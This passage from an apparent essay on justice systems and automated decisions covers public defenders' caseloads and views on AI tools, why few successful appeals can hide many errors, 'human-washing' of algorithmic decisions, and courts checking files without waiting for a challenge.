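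The rule would have limited reach in any case. It would govern federal trials, but state courts handle most American prosecutions, and most convictions come from guilty pleas. The federal evidence rules also largely don't apply to bail hearings or sentencing, so the rule wouldn't cover a risk score like the one in *Loomis*.

### What public defenders say they need

Most of these rights depend on a lawyer with time to use them. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, cite caseloads of up to 525 misdemeanours per public defender in Utah and up to 1,000 clients in Louisiana. If a lawyer works 1,600 hours a year, 1,000 clients get just over an hour and a half each. In one of the Colorado felonies with 50 recordings, reviewing the recordings alone could take all of that time.

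Cheong and colleagues interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and an investigator between March 2025 and March 2026. The interviewees thought software was most promising for transcribing, summarising and organising large amounts of digital evidence. They wanted much less help from it with strategy or in court, where the work depends on judgment and the client's trust.

All of them had tried AI, but most (59%) had never used it for work. Cost was one obstacle. One lawyer who takes public cases couldn't afford a subscription to Westlaw, a standard legal database, and relied on a free one from the state bar. Some offices banned all but a few approved tools. All the interviewees worried about confidentiality, and several wanted a closed system that would keep clients' data in the office. One complained that training courses focused on the dangers of AI and gave little practical advice.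 The interviewees also found the available tools disappointing.

These are the views of 17 people, six of them law professors. Few of the lawyers invited agreed to take part, and the busiest defenders probably had the least time for an interview. But the account fits what defence lawyers in Colorado said about their recordings.

A prosecutor's office that buys evidence software could give the defence access to the same search tools, with separate storage so that prosecutors can't see what the defence searches for. The defence could then look for exculpatory passages without buying its own system. The defence would still need the original files, because the tool can miss the same passage for both sides.

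### Few appeals, many errors

Agencies often cite a low number of successful appeals as evidence that their decisions are sound. The number of errors that appeals correct is

corrected errors = decisions × error rate × share of wrong decisions that people contest × success rate

Say an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. If 6% of the people with a wrong decision contest it and 70% of them succeed, appeals correct 21 decisions:

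10,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 × 0.7 = 21

The agency can truthfully report that appeals overturned only about 0.2% of its decisions, while 479 errors remain.

The success rate of appeals, by contrast, overstates the error rate. If 1% of the people with a correct decision also appeal, they add 95 appeals to the 30 from people with wrong ones. Even if all 95 fail, 21 of 125 appeals succeed, or about 17%, more than three times the true error rate. People are more likely to appeal when they know a decision is wrong, so appealed cases aren't typical. An agency needs to review a random sample of uncontested decisions to know how often it errs.

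The 6% in this example is the share of defendants who respond to debt collection lawsuits in Los Angeles. Responding to a lawsuit isn't quite the same as appealing, but not responding is just as hard to interpret. Some of the other 94% know that they owe the money. Others may never have received the papers, or can't take a day off work to go to court. Nobody could tell from their silence which judgments the auditors would later find defective.

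### When review only looks fair

People may also accept a decision because they believe a human checked it. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

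Participants thought a decision by an algorithm alone was less fair than one by a human. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, removed the difference among White and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals.

The experiments measured how fair the decisions seemed, not whether they were correct. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight gives legitimacy to a flawed system. An agency could do this just by adding an official's name to each letter. If recipients then trust the decisions more, fewer may appeal, and the agency's record will look better even though it has corrected nothing. The researchers didn't test whether appeals fall, but the risk is a good reason to tell people what the reviewer did, including which documents she read, and whether she could change the result.

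### Should courts check without waiting for a challenge?

Under European consumer law, the CJEU has long required national courts to look for unfair contract terms even if the consumer doesn't raise them, because many consumers don't know their rights or can't afford to enforce them. Staff at the Los Angeles court also check default judgment requests, although the audit suggests they miss a lot.

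When the law requires sworn evidence of the last payment before judgment, a court that refuses to enter judgment without it is only applying the rule, whether or not the debtor turns up. The usual objection in adversarial systems is that a judge who looks for arguments on behalf of one side stops being neutral. That objection has some force if the judge starts to invent defences, but much less if the judge is checking a condition the law already sets.

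Unprompted checks take time, and the court can find only what the file contains. In the debt case with two dates, a clerk can see that the account statement contradicts the complaint. If the man had paid the debt in cash and the company never recorded it, no clerk could discover that from the file, so the man would have to tell the court himself.

Courts and agencies should routinely check for errors that their own files can reveal, particularly where few people respond, because relying on individual challenges to catch those errors mostly benefits whoever brought the claim. For routine debt claims, software makes these checks easier than they used to be, since it can compare every date in a file before a person looks at it. Individual challenges should be left to supply facts that the files don't contain.

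The agency can also use challenges to decide which cases to examine in its routine checks. If the claimant proves that her job at the bakery ended, the agency should search for other refusals in which the same version of the program counted income from an old record. It can then ask the employers in those cases for current figures and reopen the cases it got wrong, including those of people who never complained.
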